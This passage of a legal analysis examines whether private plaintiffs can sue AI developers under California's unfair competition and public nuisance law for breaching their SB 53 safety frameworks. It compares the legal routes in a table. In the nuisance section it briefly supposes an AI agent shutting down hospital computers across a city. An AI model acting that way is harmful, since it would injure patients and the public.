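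SB 53's limits are also part of its policy, which makes such a challenge harder. In *Capito v. San Jose Healthcare System, LP* (2024), a patient complained that a hospital had charged evaluation fees for two emergency-room visits without warning her beforehand. Detailed state and federal rules already required hospitals to disclose prices in certain ways, and the patient did not allege that the hospital had broken them. Justice Liu, writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, held that the UCL did not require hospitals to disclose the fees in other ways. Requiring additional disclosure would have upset the balance those rules struck between price transparency and access to emergency care.

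The court did not choose among the tests for unfairness, but it treated the existing rules as relevant to whether the hospital had acted unfairly. Axelrad (2025), in *'Unfairness' in consumer protection cases*, called the decision a step toward narrowing the definition of unfairness. The developer with $450 million in revenue could rely on the decision, because lawmakers deliberately set SB 53's threshold at $500 million.

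*Capito* is less useful to a large developer that breaks its statutory framework, because the patient in that case wanted more from the hospital than the rules required. Here, the plaintiff wants the developer to do what SB 53 already requires.

The conduct must also be closely connected to the policy. Hodsdon cited United Nations and International Labour Organization declarations against slavery and the worst forms of child labor, but Tashima found them too remote from the contents of a chocolate label. He compared the claim to a 2002 case in which a supermarket chain closed a store and kept it empty so that no competitor could move in. The Court of Appeal had found that practice too far removed from a state policy against urban blight. A framework breach is much closer to SB 53's policy because the act specifically requires developers to comply with their frameworks.

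### The objection that this evades a bar

If a court has held that SB 53 bars borrowed claims, the developer will object that an unfairness claim is the same claim relabeled. Under *Cel-Tech*, a plaintiff cannot "plead around" a bar in this way. The objection should succeed if the plaintiff calls the conduct unfair only because it breached the framework. If the legislature wanted only the Attorney General to sue over these breaches, it should not matter which prong a private plaintiff uses.

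The objection is weaker against a hacked company that sues under the Section 5 test, since it could prove its case without citing SB 53. The objection is weakest against a claim of deception because, as in *Zhang*, a business can be liable for misleading its customers even if another statute bars private claims over the same conduct.

A developer might cite *Hodsdon* to argue that a disclosure law can block a UCL claim. The supply-chain transparency law required Mars to describe on its website its efforts against forced labor. Judge Tashima wrote that requiring disclosures on labels as well could "arguably impinge" on that law. But Faegre Drinker's *No Duty to Disclose Labor Issues on Product Labels* points out that the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the law gave Mars a safe harbor. Mars had also posted the required disclosures, and the plaintiff did not accuse it of saying anything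 false. The case is therefore a poor precedent for a developer that broke its own published framework.

Under *Cel-Tech*, SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith probably would not protect a developer from a UCL deception claim either. The court held that the Unfair Practices Act had not made some sales below cost lawful just by punishing only others. It did find a safe harbor in a later provision, which stated that cellular companies "shall be permitted" to sell phones below cost in a good-faith effort to match competitors' prices. SB 53's exception is closer to the Unfair Practices Act's limited ban than to that provision, because it only narrows SB 53's own ban on false statements.

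### Public nuisance

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that is injurious to health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community, or a considerable number of people, at the same time. The Penal Code makes creating a public nuisance a misdemeanor, so a UCL plaintiff can challenge it as an unlawful practice.

The plaintiff must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant's conduct is a substantial factor in causing it. Interference is usually unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social value of the defendant's conduct. A plaintiff could probably meet these requirements if an AI agent shut down hospital computers across a city, but probably not if a model has harmed nobody, even if its developer skipped every test in its framework.

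Courts can stop a nuisance before it happens, but the plaintiff must show that the harm is likely, not just possible. In 1996, the California Supreme Court considered a nuisance claim by a family who feared electromagnetic fields from power lines near their home. To rule for the family, a court would have had to find that reasonable people would substantially fear physical harm from the fields. That finding would have contradicted the state utilities regulator, which had concluded that the evidence did not support such a fear.

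AI developers' own warnings make it easier to argue that fear of their products is reasonable. In their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits attribute to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, an estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. These warnings make it difficult for Anthropic to call the fear irrational, but they do not show that a particular model will soon injure people in California. A judge would also have to consider the benefits of the models the nonprofits want to stop.

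The California Department of Justice argues in its complaint against OpenAI that people and organizations that depend on the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. If a court treated those costs as an interference with the public's rights, the plaintiff could point to this more immediate harm and would not have to predict a disaster.

SB 53 is unlikely to bar a nuisance claim. The Civil Code exempts conduct that a statute expressly authorizes, but SB 53 does not expressly authorize a developer to release a model without running a test it promised or to run experiments that attack other companies.

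### Choosing among the routes

The table compares borrowing SB 53's framework duty with the other routes. Under every route, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and only those who paid the developer are likely to get restitution.

| Route | What the plaintiff must prove | Who could use it | Risk of a statutory bar | Possible injunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow SB 53 | The developer broke a commitment in its framework | Prosecutors, customers, hacked companies, rivals and watchdogs | Moderate, mainly because of the word "only" | Comply with the framework |
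| Fraudulent prong | A specific statement was likely to deceive the public | Prosecutors, and customers who relied on the statement | Low | Correct or stop making the statement |
| Unfair prong | Depends on the test; often a serious harm that outweighs the benefits | Prosecutors, customers and perhaps hacked companies; rivals need to show harm to competition | Low if the claim does not depend on SB 53, higher if it does | Stop the unfair practice |
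| Borrow public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with the public, or a likely one | Prosecutors; private plaintiffs may also need to show a special injury | Low | Remove the danger, even by steps the developer never promised |

The fraudulent prong is the most established alternative, but an injunction under it might do little to improve safety. A developer could obey an order to stop misleading customers by deleting its promise to test models. It could also escape an order based on SB 53 by changing its framework, but it would have to justify the change publicly.

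A nuisance order could do much more to improve safety, but it requires much more serious facts. A missing test by itself is not a nuisance, and a watchdog that discovers one before anyone is hurt probably never believed the developer's promise. That watchdog would therefore have the most to lose if a court barred UCL claims that borrow SB 53 violations.

Plaintiffs can plead several of these theories in one complaint, since they need to win on only one. But the hacked company should keep its framework claim separate from any allegation of deception, so that the judge does not require it to show reliance.
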